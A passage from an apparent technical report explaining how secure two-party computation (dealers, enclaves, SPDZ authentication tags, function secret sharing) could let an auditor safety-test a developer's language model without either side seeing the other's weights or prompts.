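The lower two rows are rough because they combine speed-ups that different teams measured on different machines. All four protocols also guard against cheating, which slows them down. Matrix triples would shorten the times considerably. Still, nobody would prepare a language model's triples one at a time.

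### Expanding short seeds

A pseudorandom correlation generator, a technique that became practical in 2019, removes the need to send even the auditor's share of *C* in full. Each party expands a short seed on its own, and the two long outputs are related in the way that multiplication requires.

The construction starts from a list that is almost entirely zeros. For example, the auditor might have a list of a million entries with 1s in only a hundred positions, which it keeps secret. The developer has a secret number, and the parties want shares of that number times each entry. They use function secret sharing, which splits a function into two keys whose outputs add up to the function's value. The keys are very short when the function is zero everywhere except at one point, so a hundred pairs of short keys cover all million entries.

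Next, both parties apply the same public matrix to their lists, which mixes the million entries into, say, half a million. Mixing uses only additions and multiplications by known numbers, so the shares remain valid. The mixed list looks random to anyone who doesn't know where the hundred entries were. The parties now have the raw material for half a million oblivious transfers, and they have exchanged little more than the keys. Later versions produce triples directly.

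Sun and Makri report that the 2019 version is up to 46.8 times as fast as ordinary OT extension. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration* notes that such generators reduce communication but require substantial computation, at least for triples protected against cheating.

Their security rests on learning parity with noise, which is essentially the problem of finding those hundred positions from the mixed list. How hard this is depends on the public matrix. Silver, a 2021 design, used a structured matrix to make the expansion 19 times faster. In 2023 Srinivasan Raghuraman, Peter Rindal and Titouan Tanguy showed that this structure made it vulnerable to practical attacks. Anyone who had used Silver for an audit in 2022 would then have had reason to worry about the recorded messages.

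### A chip as the dealer

An enclave inside a processor can also act as the dealer. In *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware*, Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues present such a system, Otak, which lets two cloud providers jointly run a neural network without seeing its weights or inputs. Otak uses the trusted hardware only in the offline phase, so the hardware never handles the weights or inputs.

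In Otak's first design, an enclave at each provider made both the Beaver triples and the keys for function secret sharing, which Otak uses for the non-linear steps. The designers then moved the triples out of the enclaves and produced them with homomorphic secret sharing, in which each party computes on its shares alone. This reduced the code inside the enclaves to fewer than 1,300 lines and, for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, cut network traffic at least 7.6-fold compared with earlier work. Finally, they replaced the single enclave at each provider with three from different manufacturers, which make the keys jointly, so an attacker who breaks into one manufacturer's enclaves still does not learn the keys.

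The third stage addresses the risk that an enclave will leak. Nawaz and colleagues say this can happen through software bugs, power measurements, taps on the wires between chips, and backdoors planted by the manufacturer or a supplier. A leaking enclave that makes triples is as harmful as a dealer who colludes. The prototype Nawaz and colleagues built, running on Microsoft Azure and Amazon's cloud, cost 5.4 to 385 times less per inference than earlier two-party systems that used cryptography alone. It assumes that both providers follow the protocol.

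Other designs have the chip generate all the material. DFA, an accelerator that *Trusted Hardware Acceleration* builds on, puts a protected module in each server. The two modules check each other's software, agree on a key and generate each side's material when the computation needs it. Because they send almost nothing, offline traffic for one query to a small language model fell from 17.1 GB to 0.1 GB. The paper's successor design, VIGOR-DFA, "relocates trust to the modules rather than removing it", and its guarantee does not cover physical attacks. This is awkward for an audit, because the developer's module would be in the developer's own building.

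### Who could be the dealer in an audit

The developer and the auditor each need a dealer that will not help the other, and the developer has the most to lose. The UK's AI Security Institute has the technical skill, but it tests models itself, so a developer might see it as another auditor. Cloud companies could generate the triples easily, but several invest in AI developers or compete with them. A second auditing firm would want future business from the developer. A standards body with no role in testing looks like a better candidate, though it would have to build the service and persuade both sides that it deletes its copies of the triples.

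Deletion matters because if an honest dealer has stored *A* or the seeds, a break-in a year after the test can still expose the model. The dealer also has to handle a fairly large amount of data. For a model with 200 such matrices and 500 prompts, the auditor's shares of *C* alone would come to about 420 GB.

If the two sides can't agree on a dealer, they can still make triples by oblivious transfer, homomorphic encryption or a correlation generator, but this takes more traffic and computing time. Doing without a dealer is harder for the non-linear steps. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration* explains that none of these methods yields the keys for function secret sharing. To make those keys themselves, the parties have to run another secure computation, with one round of messages for every level of a binary tree. The paper cites a recent design, KORD, that makes the keys without a dealer on paired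 chips, but this again requires trusting hardware.

Without a dealer, the developer also loses a stronger kind of privacy. If an honest dealer draws truly random shares and delivers them safely, no computer, however powerful, can extract the weights from the messages. Two parties with only a communication line between them can't get this guarantee, because if they could make triples that securely, they could also carry out oblivious transfer that securely, and cryptographers have proved that impossible. Every dealer-free method therefore depends on some problem being hard to solve.

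### What a recording could reveal later

Suppose the auditor saves every message from an audit, including those from the offline phase, and years later someone finds a fast way to solve the problem that protected the oblivious transfers. The auditor could then work out the developer's share of *A* from the saved messages, add its own share and the masked weights, and recover the model. The developer could recover old prompts in a similar way.

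An outsider who recorded the traffic would first have to remove the connection's encryption, which is a real possibility. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt later. A dealer who sends shares over the internet faces the same danger, and can avoid it by delivering them on a disk.

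How much this matters depends on how long the secrets stay valuable. A model may be worth little to a competitor after a few years, once newer models have overtaken it, but questions about biological weapons could remain dangerous for decades.

### The December 2026 statement

The worry became more concrete on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. According to the statement, they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards from the US standards institute NIST, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first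 half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms or say how severe the weaknesses are. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Three days earlier, the NSA and two other US government offices had said only that the discoveries affect "some cryptography currently in use" and present no "immediate and widespread threat".

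An auditor therefore cannot tell from the statement whether a particular method of making triples is safe, but it can check which kind of mathematics each method relies on.

| Way of making triples | What its privacy rests on |
|---|---|
| Oblivious transfer with extension, as in MASCOT | Usually an older public-key method, such as Diffie–Hellman key exchange, for the first transfers, then symmetric ciphers and hash functions |
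| Paillier encryption, as in Orlandi's protocol | An older public-key problem, which anyone who can factor a certain large number can solve |
| Lattice encryption, as in SPDZ and LowGear | Structured lattice problems |
| Pseudorandom correlation generators | Learning parity with noise, plus some ordinary oblivious transfers to set up the seeds |
| A dealer or a chip | The dealer's or chip's honesty, plus whatever encryption protects the delivery |

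If a weakness affects a method in the first two rows, a software update will protect later audits but not the messages from earlier ones. Oblivious transfer would be easier to repair, because only the first transfers use public-key cryptography and the parties can switch those to a post-quantum method.

In November, Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm for some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, lattice problems in which an attacker has to recover a secret from equations containing small errors. The "Ring" and "Module" versions add algebraic structure to make encryption faster. The joint statement says that the newly announced weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's papers. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers reviewed the papers and estimated that an attack on the smallest NIST parameters would need far more than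 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Anthropic reported no better attack with ordinary computers, and some of its results strengthen the case for lattices without the extra structure.

That reassurance applies only partly to triples. The new algorithm gains its advantage as the degree, a measure of the size of each structured block, grows very large. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) gives the degrees in the NIST standards as 256, 512 or 1,024. Homomorphic encryption commonly uses degrees of several thousand or more, so its designers need their own estimates. Any such attack would still require a large quantum computer.

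Another line of attack uses ordinary computers. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, derives a faster attack on Ring-LWE with certain kinds of secrets and errors. The derivation depends on a theorem from other recent preprints, and the attack would start to help only at astronomically large sizes. The text is presented as an exposition for mathematicians to check and does not claim a practical attack.

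CIRG expects researchers to improve the quantum attack soon, and recommends that engineers build systems that let them switch schemes quickly. In an audit, switching would limit the damage to tests already run. A developer that wants to protect those tests too has to choose its method before it sends out the first masked weight.

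## From 2012: protection against a party that cheats

Even when the triples are made correctly, a party can tamper with the result. In the earlier multiplication of 7 by 12, a party that added 1 to the opened number *e* changed the product from 84 to 96. Adding δ to *e* adds δ·*b* + δ·*d* to the result. Because *b* + *d* = *y*, the parties end up with shares of (*x* + δ)·*y*. In the example, they multiplied the input, 12, by a weight of 8 instead of 7. The other party can't notice the change, because the altered *e* is as random as the true one.

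A developer that wanted its model to look safer could add a large number to its share of the logit for "Sorry", so that almost every answer would begin with a refusal, whatever the prompt. The auditor might then record harmful help on 1% of the prompts instead of 7%. The auditor would have no reason to suspect the figure, since a safe model would also score 1%.

### A tag on every hidden number

The usual remedy comes from SPDZ, a protocol that Damgård, Pastro and colleagues presented in *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption* (2012). SPDZ gives every hidden number a message authentication code (MAC), a hidden tag that exposes any change to the number. The tag of *x* is *α·x* modulo a prime number *p*, where *α* is a random secret key. The key stays the same for the whole run, and the parties hold additive shares of it, of every number and of every tag.

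Sharing the key solves what Damgård and colleagues called a "chicken and egg" problem. Checking a tag requires the key, but anyone who knows the key can forge tags. Earlier protocols avoided the problem by giving each party its own key and tagging every share under the other parties' keys, which made the work grow with the square of the number of parties. In SPDZ, the work grows in proportion to the number of parties.

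This example works modulo 101, with *α* = 37 and *x* = 20. The tag is 37 × 20 = 740, which is 33 modulo 101.

| | Developer | Auditor | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key *α* | 12 | 25 | 37 |
| Number *x* | 61 | 60 | 20 |
| Tag *αx* | 90 | 44 | 33 |

To open *x*, the parties exchange their shares, 61 and 60, and add them to get 20 modulo 101. To check it, each party multiplies 20 by its share of the key and subtracts the result from its share of the tag. The developer gets 90 − 240 = −150, or 52 modulo 101. The auditor gets 44 − 500 = −456, or 49. These check numbers add up to 101, which is 0 modulo 101, so the parties accept the opened value.

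Now suppose the developer sends 66 instead of 61, so both parties read *x* as 25. The auditor's check number becomes 44 − 625 = −581, or 25. If the developer follows the rules from here on, its check number is 90 − 300 = −210, or 93. The sum is 118, or 17, so the auditor knows something is wrong.

To avoid detection, the developer would have to add 84 to its check number, because raising *x* by 5 raises the correct tag by 37 × 5 = 185, which is 84 modulo 101. The developer knows it changed *x* by 5, but it doesn't know *α*. Each of the 101 possible keys would require a different correction, so its chance of guessing the right one is 1 in 101. With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, which some current systems use, the chance is about 1 in 2.3 × 10¹⁸.

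Each party must publish a commitment to its check number, a value that fixes the number without revealing it, before either party discloses its number. Otherwise, if the auditor announced 25 first, the developer could answer 76 and make the sum 0.

In the 2012 protocol, the parties revealed *α* itself after committing, so they could not use the key again. The check described here follows the form in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, which keeps the key hidden so that the parties can go on to the next prompt with the same stock of tagged triples. They must still stop after a failed check, because it can reveal the key to the party that cheated. The developer in the example knows that its change was 5 and sees that the sum is 17. Since the sum equals −5*α*, it can work out that *α* is 37 and forge every later tag.

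### Tags during the computation

Neither party can tag its own input, because neither knows the key. The offline phase therefore supplies random numbers that already have tags. Suppose one of these numbers is 13, with the tag 77, and only the developer learns the number. To enter the weight 20, the developer announces the difference, 7. One party adds 7 to its share of the number, and each party adds 7 times its share of the key *α* to its share of the tag. The tag rises by 7 × 37 = 259, which is 57 modulo 101. The new tag is 77 + 57 = 134, which is 33 modulo 101, the correct tag for 20.

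The tags of two numbers add up to the tag of their sum, since *αx* + *αy* = *α*(*x* + *y*). Once *e* and *d* are open, Beaver's formula for a product uses only additions and multiplications by known numbers, so if *a*, *b* and *c* have tags, the parties can compute a tag for *xy* without sending anything more. With tags, the parties store twice as many numbers and do roughly twice the arithmetic.

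They also don't have to check every opening separately. Damgård and colleagues postponed the check to the end of the run and combined all the opened numbers into one sum. Before adding, the parties multiply each opened number and its tag by a random coefficient. Without the coefficients, a developer could raise one number by 5 and lower another by 5, and the errors would cancel. The parties draw the coefficients only after they have opened everything, so a cheating party has to choose its errors before knowing them. It succeeds with a probability below 2/*p*, however many numbers the check covers.

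Until the check, the parties may be working with wrong numbers. This is safe for additions and multiplications because every intermediate value they open is masked. The check can therefore wait until just before they reveal the result.

Tampering is more dangerous when it affects a comparison. If the developer adds 5 to a hidden number just before the protocol tests whether it is positive, the outcome changes only when the number lies between −5 and 0. The developer can therefore learn something about the auditor's data from any visible effect on the result. Cryptographers call this selective failure. VIGOR-DFA, the design in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration*, therefore checks every opened number before a comparison or other non-linear step uses it, and each check takes two network round trips.

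Rescaling also becomes harder. Mohassel and Zhang's method, in which each party rescales its own share, doesn't work for tags because the results don't add up to *α* times the rescaled number. The next check would therefore fail even if both parties were honest. VIGOR-DFA's exact method for signed numbers uses 307 tagged multiplications in 309 successive rounds. That takes 30.9 milliseconds on a local network, and the parties can rescale many numbers during the same rounds. Network delay adds more time than the amount of data does. A related procedure, which splits a number into its bits, needs 123 successive openings and would take about 17 seconds over a long-distance connection. VIGOR-DFA's compiler uses these exact methods only where a faster one doesn't meet the requirements.

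### Checking one triple against another

A tag proves that a number hasn't changed since it was tagged, but not that *c* was equal to *ab* in the first place. In SPDZ's offline phase, a cheating party can turn *c* into *ab* + Δ, where Δ is an error that it chooses. The wrong *c* then gets a valid tag, and every product made with that triple is off by Δ.

To find such errors, the parties sacrifice a second triple, *f*, *g* and *h*, where *h* should equal *fg*. They draw a random number *t* and open

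*ρ* = *t·a* − *f* and *σ* = *b* − *g*.

The second triple's numbers serve as masks here, so the openings reveal nothing about *a* or *b*. The parties then compute shares of

*t·c* − *h* − *σ·f* − *ρ·g* − *σ·ρ*

and open the result. If both triples are correct, all the terms cancel and the result is 0. If the first triple is off by Δ and the second by Δ′, the result is *t*Δ − Δ′.

For example, if *a* = 3, *b* = 4, *f* = 6, *g* = 9, *h* = 54 and *t* = 10, again modulo 101, then *ρ* is 24 and *σ* is −5. With the correct *c* = 12, the expression is 120 − 54 + 30 − 216 + 120 = 0. If a cheating party has changed *c* to 17, the expression is 50. The party could hide this by also making *h* too large by 50, but it would have to know *t* before the triples exist, and the chance of guessing it is again 1 in 101.

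The parties discard the second triple because its numbers have been used as masks. The offline phase must therefore produce two triples for every multiplication in the test. The parties can use the same value of *t* for all the pairs, and they can run this check days before anyone enters a weight or a prompt.

When Damgård and colleagues ran SPDZ between three computers on a local network, multiplying two 64-bit numbers took 0.05 milliseconds online. At that rate, the 2.15 billion multiplications for the example matrix would take about 30 hours online if the parties did them one number at a time.

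A dealer that makes the triples can compute *c* correctly without sacrificing any, but it also knows the key *α*. If it gives the key to the developer, the developer can forge any result and still pass all the auditor's checks. In SPDZ, each party draws its own share of the key, so no outsider ever has the whole key.

### Why powers of two need extra bits

The tags rely on a prime modulus, but many systems for neural networks calculate modulo 2⁶⁴. With a power-of-two modulus, a cheating party can forge some tags with a probability of one half.

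With modulus 128 and the same key and number, the tag is 740, or 100 modulo 128. If the developer raises *x* by 64, half the modulus, the tag must rise by 64 when the key is odd, but stays the same when the key is even because 64*α* is then a multiple of 128. The developer can guess which case applies and be right half the time. The change to *x* is large, turning 20 into 84, which stands for −44 when the upper half of the range represents negative numbers.

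A longer key wouldn't help while the modulus stays the same, because the developer needs to know only whether the key is even. The same trick works modulo 2⁶⁴ with a change of 2⁶³.

In 2018 *SPDZ2k*, by Cramer, Damgård and colleagues, repaired the tags by making the modulus larger than the numbers need. If the real numbers have *k* bits, the parties calculate modulo 2^(*k*+*s*), use a random key of *s* bits, and ignore the top *s* bits of every result. In the example, if *k* and *s* are both 7, the modulus is 16,384 and there are 128 possible keys. To raise *x* by 64, the developer now has to change the tag by 64*α*, which can be 0, 64, 128 and so on up to 8,128. These values are all different modulo 16,384, so the developer has to guess the entire key, and its chance of success falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 128.

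A cheating party can still forge a change of 8,192, half of the new modulus, with a 50% chance of passing the check. That change affects only the top bits, which nobody uses. But those bits can contain information about earlier hidden numbers, so the parties add a random multiple of 2^*k* to a result before they open it for checking.

Cramer and colleagues describe their tags as no less efficient than the standard ones for prime moduli. But with 64 extra bits, a 64-bit number grows to 128 bits, and its tag is also 128 bits long. Designers can avoid this by using a prime modulus and accepting slower arithmetic, as VIGOR-DFA does with 2⁶¹ − 1.

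### What a stopped run leaves open

SPDZ provides security with abort. If one party cheats, the other detects it with near certainty and stops the run, but may get no result. Damgård and colleagues point out that no protocol can guarantee completion when most of the parties may be dishonest. The same limit applies to two parties, because if one cheats, the one honest party is not a majority.

A cheating party may also learn the result first and stop the run before the other party sees it. In the running example, the auditor can prevent this by ensuring that the developer never receives the percentage. The developer can still break the connection halfway through. It wouldn't know the result, but it has tested its own model and may well expect a bad one.

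An auditor left without a result also has little to show a regulator, because SPDZ does not identify who cheated. With only two parties, an honest auditor can conclude that the fault lies with the developer, but the developer can say the same about the auditor, and a faulty graphics card or a corrupted message also makes the check fail. Damgård and colleagues knew how to identify a cheating party, but not while keeping their protocol efficient. A contract could partly solve this by requiring both sides to report every stopped run and repeat it with fresh triples. Repeating a run takes time and uses more triples, but the prompts stay secret in the meantime.

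A developer can sometimes learn a hidden bit from whether a run stops, as with the altered transfers in Gilboa's method, so limiting the number of repeats protects the auditor as well.

Tags protect numbers only from the moment a party enters them, so they don't stop a developer from entering a safer model's weights.

### Which party to guard against

Most systems for running neural networks privately are designed for a company and its customers. The company's server holds the model, and a client sends a private input, such as a medical scan. For years, designers usually assumed that both parties would follow the protocol.

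Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues showed in *Muse* (2021) that many of the leading systems were vulnerable when that assumption failed. A client that departed from the protocol could learn the model's weights with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that uses only a model's ordinary answers. The attack also worked on much deeper networks than earlier attacks could handle. Chandran, Gupta and colleagues wrote in *SIMC* (2022) that malicious clients can extract the whole model.

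In an audit, the auditor is the client. Even if the auditor is honest, an intruder who controls its computers could depart from the protocol. An auditor that receives one percentage for 500 prompts learns far less from a run than a client who receives an answer to every query, so the figures from *Muse* don't apply directly to an audit. But a developer that relies on a semi-honest protocol has no proof that its weights are safe from a cheating auditor.

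Lehmkuhl and colleagues also built a defence, Muse, which uses tags to make the client follow the protocol. Its online phase is 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than that of a comparable semi-honest protocol and sends 1.4 times as much data. Most of the extra work is in the offline phase. Fang, Zheng and Gu estimate in *CRISP*, a 2026 paper, that across both phases Muse uses about 15 times the resources of Delphi, the semi-honest system it builds on. They report that SIMC then cut Muse's computation at least fourfold and its communication more than 28-fold. Their own system, CRISP, needs up to 94% less communication than SIMC and up to 43% less time.

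All three systems protect the server from the client and trust the server to follow the protocol. The reason, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the Muse paper, is that companies that host models have reputations to lose, whereas clients can be anyone.

This reasoning is weaker for an audit. A company usually gains nothing by returning a wrong answer about one patient's scan, but a developer under audit gains directly from a lower failure rate, and a bad result could delay a product or attract a regulator's attention. Fear of losing a reputation also deters cheating only if someone can detect it, and nobody can detect it with plain shares. In *Conan*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) warn that a server can steal a client's inputs while still returning answers that look correct.

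Reputation does count once the protocol makes cheating visible. Being caught altering a safety test would seriously damage a large AI developer's reputation. Some protocols rely on this deterrent by offering covert security, which means that a party that cheats has a substantial chance of being caught, perhaps one in two. Covert protocols are more efficient than those with full malicious security, but at those odds a developer that cheats still has a one-in-two chance of getting a false result published.

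Malicious security is also useful when both organisations are honest. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration* lists the parts of a server that are easiest to take over, including the operating system, the graphics driver and the network software. An intruder, or an employee with a bonus at stake, could use these parts to alter the shares without the company's knowledge.

Chen and colleagues reversed the roles in Conan, which guards against a cheating server and trusts the client. The trusted client can hold the whole key *α* and check the server's work directly, so the two don't need SPDZ's resource-intensive joint procedure for multiplying tagged numbers. As a result, Conan's protocols used up to 67 times less computation and up to 163 times less communication than general protocols that guard against cheating by either side.

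| What the audit needs | Who could break it | What that party would gain | One-sided systems that prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights stay secret | The auditor, or an intruder on its computers | A copy of a valuable model | Muse, SIMC, CRISP |
| The prompts stay secret | The developer | A chance to train the model for the test | Conan |
| The auditor gets the true result | The developer | A better score | Conan |

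The auditor could also have a reason to falsify the result, for example if a competitor of the developer is paying for the test. Since only the auditor receives the percentage, it can publish a different number without cheating in the protocol. If the protocol gave both of them the result, the developer could contradict a false number, but the developer might also see the result first and stop the run.

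Using Muse for one run of an audit and Conan for another doesn't give full protection, because the developer could falsify the result in the Muse run and the auditor could try to extract the weights in the Conan run. If neither side trusts the other, they need a protocol that guards against both kinds of cheating at once. Under the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed, auditors at AAL-2 already assume that the company is not deceiving anyone, so a system like Muse or CRISP could be enough at that level, but auditors at AAL-4 could not assume this.

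### What full protection costs

The leading two-party system of this kind is Shark (Gupta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025). A dealer prepares tagged triples and tagged keys for function secret sharing, which handles the non-linear steps. The protection holds if either party cheats, provided the dealer is honest and helps neither of them.

*Trusted Hardware Acceleration* uses a performance model to estimate the cost of protocols like Shark. The test case is BERT-Base, a language model that Google released in 2018 with about 110 million weights, and one query is a single pass over 128 tokens.

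| Source of the random material | Protection | Offline material per query | Time on a local network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer | Semi-honest | 17.1 GB | 18.8 s |
| Dealer, Shark's type of protocol | Malicious | 37.6 GB | 43.9 s |
| Protected chips (DFA) | Semi-honest | 0.1 GB | 1.42 s |
| Protected chips (VIGOR-DFA) | Malicious | Under 1 MB | 3.83 s |

With a dealer, protection against cheating multiplies the offline material by 2.2 and the time by 2.3. Delivering the dealer's material takes 37.6 of the 43.9 seconds, so the computation takes little more than 6 seconds. For the auditor's 500 prompts, at one query each, the dealer would need to supply about 18.8 TB instead of 8.6 TB, and the run would take about 6 hours instead of 2.6. That is manageable for a safety test, but BERT-Base is tiny by 2026 standards.

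Malicious security adds more overhead for some tasks than for others. In SecureCROWN, which tests the robustness of a hidden model, it multiplies the time by 3.2 and the communication by 8.7.

*LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) improves on Shark by adding tags to a type of comparison key that is half the usual size, which Shark's designers had not known how to do. It runs 1.49 to 2.69 times faster than Shark and needs 66.7% less communication on BERT-Base. These figures are relative to Shark itself, so they can't simply be applied to the modelled 37.6 GB.

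VIGOR-DFA saves much more by replacing the dealer with chips. This removes the delivery step, so most of the remaining work is ordinary matrix arithmetic. Each number has three separate tags, so each party computes eight matrix products on its shares, compared with two in a semi-honest protocol. VIGOR-DFA uses three tags because a large model needs a huge number of checks. With one tag and 4.3 billion checks, a cheating party's chance of succeeding at least once could be as high as one in 268 million (about 2⁻²⁸), while three tags lower that bound to about 2⁻¹⁴⁸.

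The paper also describes ways round the tags that don't involve guessing a key:

- A server asks its chip to tag a number that the server has made up.
- It changes a number in memory after the chip has checked it but before the chip uses it.
- It resets a counter so that the chip produces the same mask twice.

VIGOR-DFA's chips block the first by tagging only results that they have computed or verified themselves. They guard against the second by copying the submitted numbers into protected storage before drawing the random coefficients, and using only that copy afterwards. They guard against the third by recording all the random material they have used. But the chips can read the inputs, so the auditor has to trust its prompts to the chip in the developer's building.

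Two parties can make the tagged keys themselves, without a dealer or special hardware. *Actively Secure Two-Party Function Secret Sharing with Dynamic Cross-Phase Verification* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, VeriFSS. For a function with 16-bit inputs, VeriFSS takes 5.7 milliseconds to make a key and 3.3 milliseconds to certify it, and the keys are only 5.4% larger than those designed for semi-honest parties. Over a connection with a round trip of 50 milliseconds, a session takes 1.15 seconds whether the parties certify one key or 64.

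A neural network needs many keys. BERT-Base applies its activation function, one of its non-linear steps, to about 4.7 million numbers per query. If each number needed one such key and the parties made the keys one after another, this would take about 7.5 hours. Many processor cores working in parallel would shorten the time, but real activation functions usually need several keys per number.

Xue and colleagues also tested VeriFSS by cheating 1,400 times during key generation, in seven ways. VeriFSS caught every attempt for six of them. For the seventh, it caught 105 of 200 attempts, exactly those in which the hidden bit under attack was 1. A party that cheats in this way learns that one bit from whether the run stops. The security proof allows for this leak, and the best earlier methods without a dealer have it too.

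Some of the best published figures for malicious security come from protocols with three computing parties. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) built *Mosformer*, which runs BERT and GPT-2 among three parties. On one block of a language model, it is up to 5.3 times faster than earlier maliciously secure protocols and sends up to 4.3 times less data. Its online phase is about as fast as that of leading semi-honest systems, including some for two parties. Three-party protocols can be this fast because they normally assume that at most one party cheats, so the two honest parties can cross-check the third.

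To use such a protocol, an auditor and a developer would need a third organisation that each trusts not to side with the other, just as they would if they used a dealer. A dealer can leave before the test begins, but the third party in a protocol like Mosformer has to keep its computers running until the last prompt.

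## From 2017: running a whole neural network, and the cost for language models

Besides multiplying, a neural network has to compare numbers, take exponentials and divide, which triples alone cannot do. When Mohassel and Zhang trained small networks on secret-shared data in 2017, they replaced these operations with simpler ones. Researchers have since moved from networks that read handwritten digits to language models with billions of weights, and much of their effort has gone into operations other than multiplication.

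### One layer of a transformer

Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers with the same structure. BERT-Base has 12 layers and represents each token by 768 numbers, so a prompt of 128 tokens enters each layer as a 128 × 768 matrix.

The parties first have to convert the prompt to this form without revealing its tokens to the developer. *BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this with another matrix product. The auditor writes each token as a row of zeros with a single 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary, and multiplying that row by the developer's table gives the token's entry. Some published costs leave this step out. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026), for example, excludes lookups in large private tables from its measurements.

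The layer then goes through ten steps.

| Step | Size for 128 tokens | Method under shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Multiply the tokens by three weight matrices to get queries, keys and values | Three 768 × 768 matrices | Matrix triples |
| 2. Multiply queries by keys to get scores | 196,608 scores | Matrix triples |
| 3. Softmax | 1,536 rows of 128 scores | Comparison, exponential, division |
| 4. Multiply the softmax weights by the values | 128 × 768 results | Matrix triples |
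| 5. Multiply by an output matrix | One 768 × 768 matrix | Matrix triple |
| 6. Add the layer's input, then normalise | 128 rows | Local addition, triples, reciprocal square root |
| 7. Expand each token to 3,072 numbers | One 768 × 3,072 matrix | Matrix triple |
| 8. GELU | 393,216 numbers | Comparison, then a table or polynomial |
| 9. Shrink each token back to 768 numbers | One 3,072 × 768 matrix | Matrix triple |
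| 10. Add the result of step 6, then normalise | 128 rows | As in step 6 |

Steps 1 to 4 are the attention mechanism, which sets how much information each token takes from every other token. Softmax turns a row of scores *x*₁, *x*₂, … into positive weights that add up to 1. It computes *e*^(*xᵢ* − *m*) for each score, where *m* is the largest score in the row, and divides each result by the sum of them all. GELU multiplies *x* by the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, so it leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to 0. Normalisation subtracts a row's mean from each number in the row and divides by the row's standard deviation.

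The parties can reuse the masked weights in steps 1, 5, 7 and 9. In steps 2 and 4, both factors depend on the prompt, so both need fresh masks every time.

The matrix products in one layer take about 930 million multiplications, while softmax and GELU together process about 590,000 numbers. On an ordinary computer, the matrix products therefore take nearly all the time. On secret-shared data, a matrix product of any size needs one round of openings before rescaling, but a softmax needs many rounds in a row. *SecDTD* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the weight matrices in steps 5, 7 and 9 account for 73% of the work in ordinary BERT-Base and 34% under encryption.

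The shift is larger in CrypTen, a library for secure computation that relies on bit-level protocols. In *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference*, Zhao and Fang (2026) used CrypTen to run Llama2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on a 512-token prompt. The run took 429 seconds and generated 702 GB of traffic. Softmax, normalisation and the activation function (this model's counterpart of GELU) accounted for 73% of the time and 79% of the traffic.

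### Converting to bits

Comparisons are difficult because neither party can tell the sign of the hidden number from its own share. Suppose the parties work modulo 16, with 8 to 15 representing negative numbers. The hidden number is −3, stored as 13, and the developer's share is 6 and the auditor's is 7. In binary, 0110 + 0111 = 1101, and the leading 1 means the number is negative.

Both shares begin with 0, so the leading 1 comes from a carry out of the lower three digits, which occurs because 6 + 7 is at least 8. If the auditor's share were 1, the sum would be 7 and the hidden number would be positive. Finding the carry is another case of Yao's millionaires' problem, because the parties have to learn whether the developer's 6 is at least 8 − 7, a number that only the auditor can compute.

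In the older of the two main methods, the parties share every bit of their two numbers and add the numbers with a Boolean circuit. Each AND gate uses a Beaver triple of single bits or an oblivious transfer. With 64-bit numbers, a carry can travel through 63 places, but a circuit that combines neighbouring places in pairs needs only about six levels, with one round each. The parties then convert the sign bit into additive shares so they can multiply by it.

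Softmax needs many such comparisons in succession, because finding the largest of 128 scores takes a knockout tournament with seven stages, each including a full comparison. To divide by *d*, the parties start with a rough guess *y* for 1/*d* and repeatedly replace it with *y*(2 − *dy*), which roughly doubles the number of correct digits each time. This uses only multiplications and subtractions, but a bad first guess means more repetitions, and the parties cannot see *d* to choose a good one.

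Lu and colleagues approximate activation functions in pieces, because the curves are simple at both ends. Their version of SiLU, which Llama models use in place of GELU, is a constant below −8, one polynomial from −8 to −4, another from −4 to 4, and almost exactly *x* above 4. The two polynomials nearly agree around −4, so putting −3.98 on the wrong side of the boundary does little harm, and the parties can use a slightly inexact comparison that takes less work. These protocols ran 9 to 20 times faster than two earlier methods and needed 80% to 95% less communication.

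### Function secret sharing on masked values

In the newer method, the parties do the comparison on a number they can both see. Before the run, a dealer picks random masks *r* for the input and *s* for the output. During the run, the parties reveal *x* + *r* to each other and use prepared keys to obtain shares of *f*(*x*) + *s*.

In an example modulo 100, the numbers 50 to 99 stand for negative numbers, and the function *f* keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The dealer picks *r* = 41 and *s* = 70 and writes a table of *f*(*z* − 41) + 70 for every *z* from 0 to 99. It splits each entry into two random shares and gives each party one column of shares. If the hidden number is 12, the parties open 12 + 41 = 53. At position 53, the developer finds 19 and the auditor finds 63. These add up to 82, which is the correct output, 12, plus the mask, 70. If the hidden number is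 −3, the parties open 38 and their shares add up to 70, which is the correct output, 0, plus the mask.

Because *s* makes 82 look random, the parties can open it too and use it as the masked input of the next step. They never learn 12, 41 or 70.

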